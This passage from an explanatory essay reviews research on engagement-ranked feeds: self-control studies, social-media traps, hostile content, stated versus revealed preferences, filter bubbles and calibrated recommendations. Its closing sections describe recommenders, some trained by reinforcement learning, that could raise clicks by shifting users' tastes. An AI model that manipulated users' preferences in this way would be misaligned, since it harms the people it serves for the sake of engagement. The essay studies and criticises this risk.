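| Online gambling (off the platform) | 0 | 7 | 5.25 |
| Exam revision (off the platform) | 9 | 3 | 4.5 |

A user who would otherwise gamble will ignore the talk, so the recommender should offer the science show, which is tempting enough to compete with gambling. If it also offers cat videos, the user picks those and gets 1 instead of 5. An extra suggestion can therefore do harm, unlike in standard models, where users can always ignore it. The recommender shouldn't offer the science show to a student who ought to be revising, because the student would watch it instead. It does better to offer the talk, or nothing, and let the student go back to work.

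Anwar and colleagues tested their method on 1,000 simulated users, who got more enrichment from it than from ranking by clicks, ratings, temptation or enrichment alone. When the platform's items were better for people than the alternatives, ranking by clicks beat ranking by enrichment, because people don't benefit from items they never open. The researchers also tested the method on real film ratings from the MovieLens website, but they had to simulate what people were offered and chose, and they assumed that temptation did not affect the ratings. The method requires an estimate of how good people's alternatives are, which they suggest getting from brief surveys. They expect it to suit services like Netflix and YouTube better than social feeds, where people take in a post almost as soon as they see it.

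Maximising engagement can leave people worse off even if they always choose the best option they are offered. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) describes a service that repeatedly suggests two items, of which the user picks the better one or neither. Popular items suit everyone fairly well, while niche items appeal strongly to a few people and little to the rest. Engagement records whether the user picked something, not how much they valued it. If fans of the niche are rare enough, the service maximises engagement by suggesting two popular items every time, so those fans never discover the items they would have loved.

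Besbes and colleagues propose an alternative that begins by offering one item of each kind and stops offering the niche one if the user's choices suggest that they are not a fan. For a company that values each round 1% less than the one before, this lowers engagement by 0.12% and raises average utility by 53.4%. An impatient company that cares only about the current round would lose 10.6% of engagement, while utility would rise by 29.3%. As the company becomes more patient and fans become rarer, the method approaches both the highest possible utility and the highest possible engagement.

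The size of the gain depends heavily on an assumption about fans. The model fixes the average value of a niche item at zero however few people like it, so the rarer the fans, the more each one must value it. If one person in a hundred is a fan, a niche item is worth 99 to that person, against 1 for a popular item. The other 99 people lose slightly while the service learns that they are not interested. Besbes and colleagues still found a similar pattern in simulations with other distributions of taste, provided that few users liked the niche. Their result is a useful counterweight to the two-selves model, where the longest sessions can leave users with nothing. A company that gives up a little engagement may be able to make its users much better off.

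### Paying for a lock

There is good evidence that many people behave as if they had two selves. For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 through Facebook and Instagram advertisements. Participants installed an app that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group could also use it to set daily limits for each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, and in most cases users could not override a limit on the spot.

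Participants were not paid to set limits, but 78% set ones tight enough to restrict their use and kept them until the last weeks of the study. Use of the six apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to have the limits for three weeks. Someone who wanted every minute they spent on Instagram would have no reason to pay for limits. Because this evidence comes from behaviour, it should carry weight even with people who distrust surveys, and it supports the view that the reflective self is more than a researcher's invention.

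The researchers separately offered some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. It was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the next three. This suggests that using the apps is partly a habit, which Kleinberg and colleagues leave out of their model. If today's overuse also increases tomorrow's, then self-control problems add more to people's use than the effect of the limits alone would suggest. Allcott and colleagues combined both results in an economic model and estimated that without such problems people would use the apps for 48 minutes less a day, or 31%. The direct effect of the limits was less than half of that, and the rest depends on assumptions about how habits build up and how demand responds.

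Participants who received neither treatment underestimated their future use by about six minutes a day, or 4%. This error is small, so the model's assumption that users can roughly predict their use looks reasonable for this group.

Paying people to use the apps less raised an index of well-being by 0.09 SD, a small gain that came mostly from better concentration and less distraction. Happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression did not change detectably. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy paper for the Hamilton Project at the Brookings Institution, reports similar effects from two other experiments. Four weeks off Facebook improved well-being by 0.09 SD, and a further five weeks off Facebook or Instagram improved a related index by about 0.05 SD.

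They also estimate that the overuse costs the average user $4.62 over three weeks, or roughly $20 billion a year across the United States. But estimates of Americans' net gain from a single platform range from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year. People can overuse something and still be glad to have it. The second row of the first table describes such a person, who regrets one item in six but is still better off for the visit.

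Participants varied widely around the average. Self-control problems accounted for less than ten minutes of use a day for 22% of them, and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% didn't want to change how much they used their phones. A feed redesigned for the average participant would restrict many people who are content with their use and do too little for those with serious self-control problems.

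The participants were volunteers at the start of the pandemic, and the surveys helped them set limits that matched their own ideals, which probably made the limits more effective. Short videos have since become far more common, and the study included nobody under 18. More importantly for the case against engagement ranking, the researchers measured time spent in apps and did not vary how the apps ranked posts. People might find a chronological feed hard to put down too. Allcott and colleagues say that researchers need to learn to distinguish addictive features from merely engaging ones. Both increase the time people spend, but users would rather be without an addictive feature if they could choose in advance.

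### When leaving alone is worse than staying

Even a user with perfect self-control may be stuck. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) measured how much American college students valued TikTok and Instagram in more than one way. First, they asked users how much money they would need to deactivate their own account for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs. To encourage honest answers, the researchers told them that they might later receive a real offer at a randomly chosen price. On average, users wanted $55 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram. By the usual standards of economics, these students benefited a good deal from the platforms.

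The researchers then asked about deactivating the accounts of all participating students at the university, including the person answering. TikTok users would now pay $24 on average for this to happen, and Instagram users would pay $6. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on having the platform on campus.

The two sets of answers are consistent if being the only one without the app is worse than having it. If life on a campus without TikTok is valued at zero, the averages imply that being a user on a campus with TikTok is worth −$24, and that being off it while others stay on is worth −$79. The $55 difference is the payment users want for leaving on their own. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), a brief on the policy implications, reports that students who did not use the platforms were even more eager to have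 them removed. Among non-users, 83% would pay to have TikTok deactivated on campus and 56% would pay to have Instagram deactivated.

The two-selves model can represent such a trap if other people's choices affect W, the value of time spent elsewhere. The user with a p of 0.8 stayed away because a nine-item visit was worth 8, from five wanted items at 1.6 each, while the same time off the app was worth 9. Then all their friends join, evenings without the app become lonelier, and W drops from 1 to 0.8. The time off the app is now worth only 7.2, so the user sensibly joins. Engagement rises from zero to nine items, but the user is worse off than before their friends joined, with 8 instead of 9.

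A company can exploit this to raise engagement by making absence more painful instead of improving its product. Bursztyn and colleagues mention the green bubbles that mark messages from people without an iPhone, which may increase iPhone sales by embarrassing people who don't have one. A notification about party photos someone has missed could have a similar effect on a social network.

The exact size of the trap is uncertain. The 2024 draft of *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* reports that the campus-wide deactivation was to go ahead only if the researchers could recruit two-thirds of a university's students, and that respondents to the Instagram survey put the chance of this at about 45%. Respondents who thought it more likely had a stronger preference for removing the platform, so doubts about the offer probably did not inflate the result. But the offer covered only four weeks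 on one campus, and the results differed when the researchers asked directly about a world without the platform. Only 33% of TikTok users preferred such a world, though 60% had put a negative value on the app in the pricing exercise. For Instagram, 57% preferred a world without it, while 46% had put a negative value on it.

The students do not seem to dislike technology in general. When Bursztyn and colleagues repeated the exercise with map apps, the students valued them highly even when asked about everyone losing access, and only 5% would have preferred a world without them. Among students who used a platform they wanted gone, 76% of Instagram users and 40% of TikTok users said they stayed mainly because they feared missing out. The sample included only college students, who may well feel this fear more strongly than other people do.

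### What people do with hostile posts

The studies of self-control and collective traps cover whole apps. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on whether a particular kind of content attracts people without doing them good. In an article for ProMarket, Jiménez-Durán explains that 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube installed a browser extension in the summer of 2022. For six weeks, it hid hostile posts and comments from a randomly chosen group of them. The extension hid any text that an algorithm predicted at least two in ten people would find rude, disrespectful or unreasonable.

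People who saw less hostility used the platforms less. Daily time on Facebook fell by about 9%, and an index of engagement across the three platforms fell by 0.054 SD. Their own posts also became less hostile. The platforms kept selecting as much hostile material for them as before, and the extension hid it. Some of the time saved went to other social media such as Reddit, so a company that made its feed less hostile might lose visitors to one that had not.

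Kalra (2024) found a much larger drop in use in an experiment with five million users of a TikTok-like platform in India. Replacing the personalised feed with randomly chosen posts cut users' exposure to content attacking minorities by 27%, but it also cut their use of the platform by 35%. A random feed removes posts people came for, such as cookery and cricket, as well as abuse, so most of the drop may be unrelated to hostility. The browser extension was a cleaner test of hostility's effect because it hid only the hostile posts.

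Neither fall in use shows whether people were better or worse off. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which 4,120 people read posts of varying hostility. Hostility made people curious, and those who saw more hostile posts were 18% more likely to click through to the comments. The researchers also asked how much money people would want for a later task that involved reading similar posts, reasoning that those who found the posts unpleasant would ask for more. By this measure, only some of the hostile posts made people worse off.

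## Do engagement-ranked feeds show people what they say they want?

A more direct way to find out whether a feed serves its users is to show them its posts and ask whether they want to see them. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) did this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023.

Participants installed a browser extension that collected the first ten posts Twitter's algorithm would have shown them and the first ten from a chronological feed. The researchers mixed the two sets in random order. For each post, they asked participants what emotions the author seemed to express, how the post made them feel, and whether they wanted Twitter to show them posts like it. For political posts, they also asked whether the post was hostile to the other side and whether it changed how participants felt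 about people on the left and right.

The chronological posts show what people get from their choice of accounts alone. Someone who follows angry people will see angry posts in any order, so only the anger above that level can come from the algorithm. But the user might want the extra anger. For example, a reader may follow a columnist for the tirades but have no way to filter out the holiday photos. The researchers therefore also needed to ask users whether they wanted to see each post.

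### What the algorithm added

The algorithm's posts expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 SD (standard deviations, which compare an effect with the normal spread between people), and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24 SD. In the raw averages from the 2023 version of the paper, about 8.5% of the chronological posts contained such hostility, against 11.6% of the algorithm's, or roughly one extra hostile post in every 32.

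Readers felt angrier after the algorithm's posts (by 0.27 SD) but also slightly happier (by 0.12 SD). Milli and colleagues had expected less anger, reasoning that a company that tests whether users come back would learn to put them in a good mood. Readers also felt worse about their political opponents (by 0.17 SD) and a little better about their own side. The researchers asked for these reactions right after each post, so the results don't show whether attitudes changed for long.

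People wanted to see the posts chosen by Twitter's algorithm only slightly more than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 SD. They wanted the algorithm's political posts less than the chronological feed's, by 0.18 SD. On a scale where yes is 1, indifference is 0 and no is −1, posts averaged 0.53 in the algorithm's feed and 0.51 in the chronological one. Political posts averaged 0.47 and 0.52. The algorithm presumably did a little better than the chronological feed with nonpolitical posts. Even its political posts got many more yeses than noes, so people were not rejecting most of what Twitter showed them.

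Still, Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. When asked, users showed a much weaker preference for the algorithm, and for political posts they preferred the feed without it. The two-selves model would predict this if political posts are moreish, though ratings of twenty posts can't show whether anyone stayed longer than they meant to.

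The participants were younger than Twitter users in general, and 77% of them leaned left. They also had to consider every post, including ones they would normally have scrolled past. The results were similar when GPT-4, an AI model, judged the posts' emotions and politics instead of the participants, so the findings about content don't depend on readers' biases. The chronological feed is an imperfect baseline because it also reflects some of the algorithm's effects. Over the years, an algorithm influences whom people follow and what authors learn to write.

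### A feed built from people's answers

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed ranked by stated preference. For each user, they took the roughly twenty posts they had asked about, put those the user had said yes to first and those the user had said no to last, and kept the top ten, breaking ties at random. Compared with the algorithm's selection, this feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile.

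But nearly all of the hostile posts that disappeared were attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The fall in partisan content likewise came almost entirely from removing posts by the reader's opponents.

A Democrat might see twenty posts, including two in which Democrats mock Republicans and two in which Republicans mock Democrats. She says she wants to see the first pair but not the second. A feed based on her answers has half as much mockery, all aimed at Republicans. She will probably find it more pleasant, but it is also closer to an echo chamber. Milli and colleagues found no significant difference in how readers felt about the two sides after seeing this kind of feed rather than Twitter's own.

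The small pool of posts may have made the problem look worse than it is. The algorithm had picked about half of the posts for engagement, so polite ones from the other side may have been scarce. A platform choosing from thousands of posts might find some by Republicans that this reader would be glad to see.

Random tie-breaking also left much of the feed's content to chance. A user with an average score of 0.5 might say yes to twelve posts, no to two, and be indifferent to the other six. The simulated feed would contain ten of the twelve, chosen at random. When the researchers broke ties by hostility, hostile posts became much less common, and readers did not see more posts from their own side than in the other feeds. A designer could therefore make a feed much less hostile without overruling anyone's answers. But the designer would be choosing the tie-breaking rule, and the Democrat in the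 example might well have preferred to keep the jokes about Republicans.

### Asking about race and religion

Research on race and religion, rather than party, found that a feed that followed people's answers would show them more posts from other groups. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) builds on evidence that people show more prejudice when they choose quickly. If so, an algorithm that learns from hurried clicks will favour a user's own group more than the user would on reflection.

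The researchers first tested this with films. They asked 981 people to choose four from a list of 42, each recommended by a stranger whose name, assigned at random, suggested a particular race and gender. Some participants had fifteen minutes and were told that this was plenty, while others had five minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds. Those in a hurry were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender seemed to belong to their own group, compared with 1.4 points for those with plenty of time.

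A second experiment, with 753 white men, found no clear preference for their own group in either condition, so people's choices only partly support the theory. The algorithms that Agan and colleagues trained on these choices fitted the theory better. In the first experiment, the algorithm trained on hurried choices moved own-group recommendations up by 2.7 places, compared with about one place for the algorithm trained on slower choices. In the second, the figures were 3.3 and 1.9. An algorithm can reveal a bias that is hard to see in the choices because it averages out much of the random variation between people.

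The researchers then had 662 Facebook users in the United States share their screens and rate how much they wanted to see posts from people near the top of their feeds. Among posts that users wanted to see equally, Facebook placed those by people of the user's own race 1.19 places higher on average. In a smaller study of Hindus and Muslims in India, the gap was 1.11 places. The researchers detected no such bias in Facebook's friend suggestions. Agan and colleagues think this is because people consider more carefully whom to add as a friend than which posts to react to, and users they surveyed described their habits the same way.

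For 104 of the Americans, the researchers also recorded the last ten posts each had reacted to or commented on. People of the user's own race had written 59.9% of these posts, compared with 50.5% of the first ten posts in the feed and 44.7% of the ten posts the user said they most wanted to see. Facebook's ranking thus favoured users' own race more than their stated preferences did, but less than their reactions and comments did.

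Milli and colleagues suggest that people's preference for their own political side is partly deliberate. Many people believe they have good reasons to avoid the other party's posts, and they will stand by those reasons on reflection. Far fewer would say they have good reasons to avoid posts from friends of another race. The posts also differed in subject. A Facebook friend of another race may write about a new baby or a broken boiler, whereas a political post from the other side is about something the two sides disagree on. It is therefore risky to predict how stated preferences would change a feed without knowing which social division is involved.

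### What people value and what they reply to

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked people about their values instead of about individual posts. In September and October 2024, they recruited 715 American X users and measured how important each user considered nineteen basic values, such as caring and tradition. An AI model then labelled the values expressed in posts from the accounts these users followed. For example, a post about volunteering at a food bank might express caring.

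The researchers then compared each person's ranking of the values with the values in the posts they could have seen and with the values the "For You" feed favoured. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists have the same order, −1 if the order is reversed and 0 if there is no relationship.

| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from accounts they followed | 0.30 | 0.30 |
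| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Posts the algorithm favoured | −0.23 | −0.04 |

People in both parties had chosen accounts whose posts broadly matched their values. But when the algorithm selected posts from those accounts, it tended to favour ones expressing values that people ranked lower, with an average correlation of −0.15. It gave more prominence to posts about following rules, security and tradition, and less to posts about caring and being dependable.

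The mismatch was larger for Democrats. A replication again found a negative correlation for Democrats (−0.20), but a slightly positive one for Republicans (0.04). The difference between the parties therefore looks more reliable than the claim that X's feed worked against everybody's values. Participants also thought the algorithm matched their values better than it did, so users might not notice such a mismatch.

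Epstein and colleagues think replies may explain the pattern. People mostly like and repost things that fit their values, but they often reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of recorded engagement, but X's 2023 formula gave predicted replies far more weight than predicted likes. If a Democrat argues with posts about tougher border controls, the algorithm predicts that she will reply to similar posts and shows her more of them.

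The explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it. The engagement data cover 24 hours and include only 961 value-labelled likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. If 6.8% of those were replies, the figures for replies rest on about 65 of them. The researchers also did not change the weight on replies to see whether the feed would change.

X has done something close to that. After the paper came out, the company's former head of product, Nikita Bier, wrote that its account of replies was no longer true. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Bier agreed predicted replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait" in people's feeds, because users who replied angrily saw more of the same. The month before, X had multiplied the weight on predicted replies by fifteen for posts by friends. Bier said this cut ragebait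 roughly tenfold. The figure is his own, but his admission about the cause supports Epstein and colleagues, since X could observe far more than 65 replies. The 2024 results are not a reliable description of X's feed at the end of 2026.

The replies also complicate the idea that users' quick reactions are a poor guide to what they want and their slower decisions a good one. Writing a reply takes longer than tapping a heart, yet likes matched people's values and replies did not. Some people who replied may have lost their temper. Others may have thought about it and decided that somebody ought to answer, like the user in an earlier example who spends the evening defending a friend. An algorithm that treats their replies as requests for more such posts is wrong about both groups, though only the first acted on impulse.

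People may want to see a post even if it doesn't match their values. A woman who ranks security low among her values may still want to know that a storm is coming. The correlations measure how far a feed reflects what people care about in general, which is only indirect evidence of what they want to read. Epstein also warned in an interview with 404 Media that a feed built around users' values could create "value echo chambers". This is a practical risk because Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) have already given users controls for ranking posts by values.

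### Choosing news for somebody else

People might avoid such an echo chamber if they thought of themselves as designing a feed instead of rating posts one by one. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) explored this with twenty Americans aged 19 to 24.

Participants had one minute to scroll through eight Facebook posts and react as they naturally would. They then saw eight similar posts and divided ten coins among them to show how much of each kind they would want in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to posts from good sources, such as established news outlets and fact-checkers, than to conspiracy theories and posts from fiercely partisan pages, although they had not reacted more often to the good sources.

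This contrast has several possible explanations. Participants made one set of choices quickly and on instinct, as instructed, and the other after some thought. They could also like all eight posts, but a coin spent on one post was not available for another, so some of the gap may come from having to decide what they wanted most. The researchers left out four people who showed no gap, because they wanted to learn how people explain it, so their sample can't show how common the gap is.

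In the interviews that followed, each participant chose one of three fictional users (a liberal activist, an undecided eighteen-year-old or a young conservative) and built a news feed for that person from fifteen posts. These feeds resembled a ranking by total engagement even less than randomly ordered feeds did. Participants put trustworthy sources near the top, and the mix of left and right was about as broad as in the engagement ranking. One participant put Fox News beside CNN so that the reader would not be "constantly bombarded with one kind of content".

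Kim and colleagues take this to suggest that ranking by stated preferences need not create echo chambers. But participants were choosing for someone else, which weakens the evidence. A partisan may sincerely believe that undecided teenagers should hear both sides, yet want to hear only one. When Milli and colleagues asked people about their own feeds, they found that people preferred their own side. The two results are compatible if people's views about what a feed should contain are more balanced than their tastes.

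Four of the twenty participants built feeds that looked much like an engagement ranking. Two did so on purpose, and one of them explained that a company would want people to stay on the site as long as possible. The other two wanted trustworthy, educational news, but they didn't know which sources were reliable and chose attention-grabbing posts instead. A recommender that followed these two participants' choices would not give them what they said they wanted, even though they had taken their time and tried to choose well.

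### Are people's answers truer than their clicks?

People may say what makes them look good rather than what they want. In Kim and colleagues' study, nobody wanted to seem like a fan of conspiracy theories, and designing a feed for an invented person was meant to reduce that pressure. But the exercise may have replaced it with pressure to seem responsible, since participants were asked to act as responsible designers in front of an interviewer.

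Agan and colleagues had a better defence. Their participants did not know that the study was about race, and none of the fifty whom the researchers asked guessed it. To hide a bias, participants would have had to keep track of how they had rated each group. The researchers also argue that people who hid their prejudices when rating posts would have hidden them when rating suggested friends, where no bias appeared. This last argument is less convincing, because participants rated how much they wanted to see each post but how familiar each suggested friend was, and a question about familiarity gives them much less reason to hide anything.

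There is also reason to believe that the answers Milli and colleagues collected were fairly honest. People who wanted to seem fair-minded would have turned down hostile posts from both sides, but the respondents turned down attacks on their own side and kept attacks on their opponents. This is also the most worrying result for ranking by stated preferences.

Vague questions may be a bigger problem. Someone who is asked whether they want to see posts "like" a news report about a school shooting might say no because they find the subject painful, dislike the reporter or have read three such reports already. Or they might just mean that they wish there were no shootings. A recommender that simply followed the answer could stop showing them news they would be upset to miss. The answer may also change. One of Kim and colleagues' participants pointed out that people might feel liberal on some days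 and not on others.

A small change in wording can alter what people say they want. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read certain news articles and how much they would ideally want to. Both answers are stated preferences, but they often differed. The researchers trained one algorithm on each kind of answer and used them to recommend one article to each of several thousand new participants. The algorithm trained on ideal preferences was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the other was more likely to recommend an article about a paternity scandal.

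In the 2,504 cases where the two algorithms would have recommended different articles, 52% of people offered the article that matched their actual preferences accepted it, compared with 40% of those offered the one that matched their ideals. Everyone then read the article they had been offered, even if they had declined it. On a seven-point scale, people who read the "actual" article enjoyed it more (4.02 to 3.52), but those who read the "ideal" article felt better off for reading it (3.91 to 3.20) and said they would pay about a fifth more for the service.

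The paper's title says that this makes users better off, but the experiment shows only that they felt better off. Someone who thinks he ought to read about pensions will probably also think that doing so did him good, so the second answer is not an independent check on the first. A hedonist would give more weight to the half-point loss of enjoyment, unless the advice later saved him some worry. To find out whether it did, the researchers would have had to follow people for months and ask what they had done with their money.

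Stated answers are still useful where behaviour is ambiguous. When someone replies to a post, for example, asking them one question would often settle whether they enjoyed it or were furious with it. Behaviour is a better guide to whether people will follow through on what they say they want. Outside the experiment, the 60% who turned down the "ideal" article would not have had to read it, so they would have gained nothing from a recommendation that matched who they hoped to be.

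## How could following preferences create a filter bubble?

A feed gives people more of what they already like, whether it follows their clicks or their survey answers. The feed that Milli and colleagues built from users' survey answers was calmer than Twitter's own, but mainly because it left out attacks on the reader's political side. Critics warned about this kind of filtering before social media existed.

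### From the Daily Me to the filter bubble

In *Republic.com* (2001), published three years before Facebook began, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein imagined readers who could each design a personal newspaper, the "Daily Me", that left out every subject and opinion they didn't care for. Sunstein thought a democracy needs citizens to come across things they would not have chosen and to have some experiences in common. He also drew on research showing that like-minded people who discuss a question among themselves tend to end up with more extreme views. *Why echo chambers form and network interventions fail* (2018) credits him with the term "echo chamber", from an essay on the years of Bill Clinton's impeachment and George W. Bush's election.

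Sunstein described readers who do their own filtering, but in *The Filter Bubble* (2011), Eli Pariser argued that algorithms now do it for them. Pariser, a progressive, noticed that his conservative friends had disappeared from his Facebook feed. He wanted to hear from them, but the algorithm had responded to his clicking more often on his progressive friends' links. In a phrase quoted in *Mechanisms and Attributes of Echo Chambers in Social Media* (2021), such systems keep refining "a theory of who you are" and what you will want next. Pariser stressed that people don't choose to enter such a bubble and can't see what it leaves out.

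The critique combines three claims, any of which could be false. Personalisation narrows what people see, the narrow selection shifts their views, and the shifted views change what they click, so the algorithm narrows the feed further.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes epistemic bubbles, in which people don't hear the other side, from echo chambers, in which they may hear it but have learned to distrust it. The distinction matters for the remedy. His definition of an echo chamber is narrower than the usual one.

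Suppose a town is arguing about a new bypass. Ben's feed has never shown him a post by the shopkeepers who oppose it, so one good post might change his mind. Carla sees their posts every day, but always with a comment saying that a rival developer pays them, so another post won't persuade her. If her side has also warned her that the shopkeepers will soon complain of being smeared, their complaints will seem to prove her side right.

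A recommender can put Ben in his position through ranking alone, but Carla's position requires people who teach distrust. A feed that favours hostile posts, as Twitter's did in 2023, gives those people a larger audience.

### How a small lead can fill a feed

Ben's situation can arise from a very slight preference. Suppose a user clicks on 55% of the posts they see about topic A and 45% of those about topic B. A feed that shows only A earns clicks on 55% of its posts. A feed that shows the two topics in proportion to the user's taste earns:

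0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.505

An algorithm that maximises clicks will therefore remove B entirely to gain 4.5 percentage points, even though the user likes B nearly as much as A.

In *Calibrated Recommendations* (2018), the Netflix researcher Harald Steck imagines a viewer who has watched 70 romances and 30 action films. If a system knows nothing else, guessing "romance" every time will be right 70% of the time, while guessing in proportion to the viewer's history will be right only 58% of the time. Knowing how popular each film is may not make the recommendations more varied. Using a large set of film ratings, Steck estimates that the most popular film in a genre is about 2.1 times as likely to be played as the tenth most popular. But this viewer is 2.33 times as likely to choose a romance as an action film, so even the tenth romance ranks above the top action film, and all ten recommendations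 are romances.

Steck's remedy is to re-rank the list so that it is "calibrated", meaning that it reflects the user's various interests in roughly their past proportions. The system picks the list with the highest value of:

(1 − λ) × total predicted score − λ × mismatch

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much calibration matters. The mismatch is the sum of p × ln(p ÷ q) over all topics, where p is a topic's share of the user's history and q is its share of the list. It is zero when the two shares are equal for every topic. It would be infinite if a topic in the user's history were missing from the list, so Steck mixes p into q with a weight of 1%.

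The table applies this to ten posts for the user who slightly prefers A. The score is expected clicks, and λ is 0.5, so both parts count equally.

| Posts about A and B | Expected clicks | Mismatch | Clicks minus mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 5.5 | 1.75 | 3.75 |
| 9 and 1 | 5.4 | 0.39 | 5.01 |
| 7 and 3 | 5.2 | 0.05 | 5.15 |
| 6 and 4 | 5.1 | 0.01 | 5.09 |

A single post about B removes most of the mismatch, because the measure gives far more weight to a missing interest than to a slightly neglected one. The best mix here is seven posts about A and three about B, just ahead of eight and two. Steck recommends a larger λ. At 0.9, the best mix is six and four, which gets four fewer clicks per hundred posts than showing only A.

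Calibration protects the interests a user has already shown. Steck points out that it doesn't help anyone out of a filter bubble, because a genre the viewer has never tried has a target share of zero. He suggests mixing a small share of other genres into the target. The result also depends on how the categories are defined, since a list can match a reader's past share of politics perfectly and still take every political post from one party.

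The two-topic example also makes narrowing look more certain than it is, because it assumes that a tenth post about A is as likely to get a click as the first. Suppose instead that each post makes the next one on the same topic two percentage points less likely to get a click. After five posts about A, a sixth would have a 45% chance, the same as the first about B. The ten posts most likely to get clicks would then include two or three about B, even without calibration. Whether real feeds narrow has to be measured, and according to the Royal Society, studies in the UK and several other countries have found that algorithmic selection generally makes people's news use slightly more diverse.

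### When the feed changes the taste

So far the user's taste has been fixed. Now suppose that after each round of posts it moves a tenth of the way towards whatever the feed has been showing:

new taste for A = old taste + 0.1 × (A's share of the feed − old taste)

If the feed shows only A, taste rises from 0.55 to 0.595 after one round. The distance to 1 shrinks by a tenth each round, so after ten rounds taste is 1 − 0.45 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.84. A proportional feed already matches the user's taste, so taste stays at 0.55.

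The company would see clicks rise from 55% to 84% of posts and might well conclude that its algorithm had become better at predicting what the user likes. Adding variety through a proportional feed would lower engagement by 4.5 points at the start, but by nearly 11 after ten rounds. Switching to calibration at that stage would not restore the user's lost interest in B, because the feed would be calibrated to the new taste of 0.84.

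If a second user starts with the opposite leaning, 45% for A and 55% for B, the algorithm shows them only B, and their taste for A falls to 16%. The two users began ten points apart and end up 69 points apart. If A and B are left-wing and right-wing commentary, this is how, according to the critique, small differences in taste produce a divided society.

All of this assumes that the drift occurs. People can instead tire of what they see most. If an all-A feed lowered the user's taste for A, the user would soon prefer B, the algorithm would switch, and the bubble would end. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) cite experiments in which content or recommendations changed people's moods, beliefs and preferences, so some influence is likely. But they say that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence of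 this kind happens in practice.

Wanting to read about gun control is also different from holding an opinion on it. The evidence that feeds shift political opinions is too weak to support the critique. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* found that cutting Facebook users' exposure to like-minded sources by about a third during the 2020 US election had no measurable effect on their attitudes. One-sided exposure might still worsen an existing tendency to polarise. In the model in *The roots of polarization in the individual reward system*, people's bias towards evidence that confirms their views is enough to polarise a group, and one-sided exposure makes the split faster and more intense.

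### Which preferences should count?

If feeds do change tastes, "give users what they want" could mean satisfying either the tastes people arrived with or the ones they have now. The user whose taste for A has risen to 0.84 gets a feed that suits them very well, so it is hard to say what went wrong on a simple preference-satisfaction theory of welfare.

Philosophers call preferences that adjust to the available options "adaptive". The standard example, the subject of a 1983 book by Jon Elster, is the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. He is no longer frustrated, but his change of mind doesn't show that the grapes were bad for him. A user who has stopped missing B may be in the same position. If so, their contentment is poor evidence that the feed serves them.

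But people acquire all their tastes somehow. A child whose parents play jazz at breakfast may grow up to love it, and nobody thinks the love is suspect. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) try to separate acceptable changes in preference from suspect ones by how they happen. They cite the philosopher Ben Colburn, who objects to hidden influences on preferences because they keep people from correctly understanding why they want what they want. This test allows learning and deliberate work on one's character but rules out manipulation and induced addiction. It would also rule out Pariser's bubble, because the people in it don't know what the algorithm has removed.

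This can happen without anyone intending it. In the example, taste drifted because the algorithm always chose the post most likely to get the next click. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made a more worrying claim in *Human Compatible* (2019). He argued that a recommender can better predict what its users will do if it makes them more predictable, according to the summary in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022).

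A variation on the example shows how changing a user's tastes could increase clicks. A user clicks on B 55% of the time and on A 45% of the time. Their taste for B can't grow, perhaps because there is little new to say about it, but their taste for A grows by the same rule as before. Over ten rounds of one post each, showing B every time gets 5.5 clicks on average. Showing A every time gets about 6.4, although it gets fewer than B in the first two rounds. A recommender designed to maximize only the next click will therefore show B, while one designed to maximize clicks over all ten rounds will show A and change what the user wants.

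Companies including YouTube and Meta have worked on recommenders that plan ahead in this way. They use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which sequences of actions earn the most reward. Carroll and colleagues tested the danger on simulated users, whose preferences shifted towards whatever they expected the feed to satisfy. Users with certain preferences chose less randomly, so a recommender could earn more engagement by shifting others towards those preferences. The researchers compared a short-sighted recommender with one that planned ahead. They also trained a planner whose score depended partly on how well its choices suited the preferences users had started with and those they would have developed under a random feed.

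| Recommender | Value by users' current preferences (engagement) | Value by their starting preferences | Value by preferences under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
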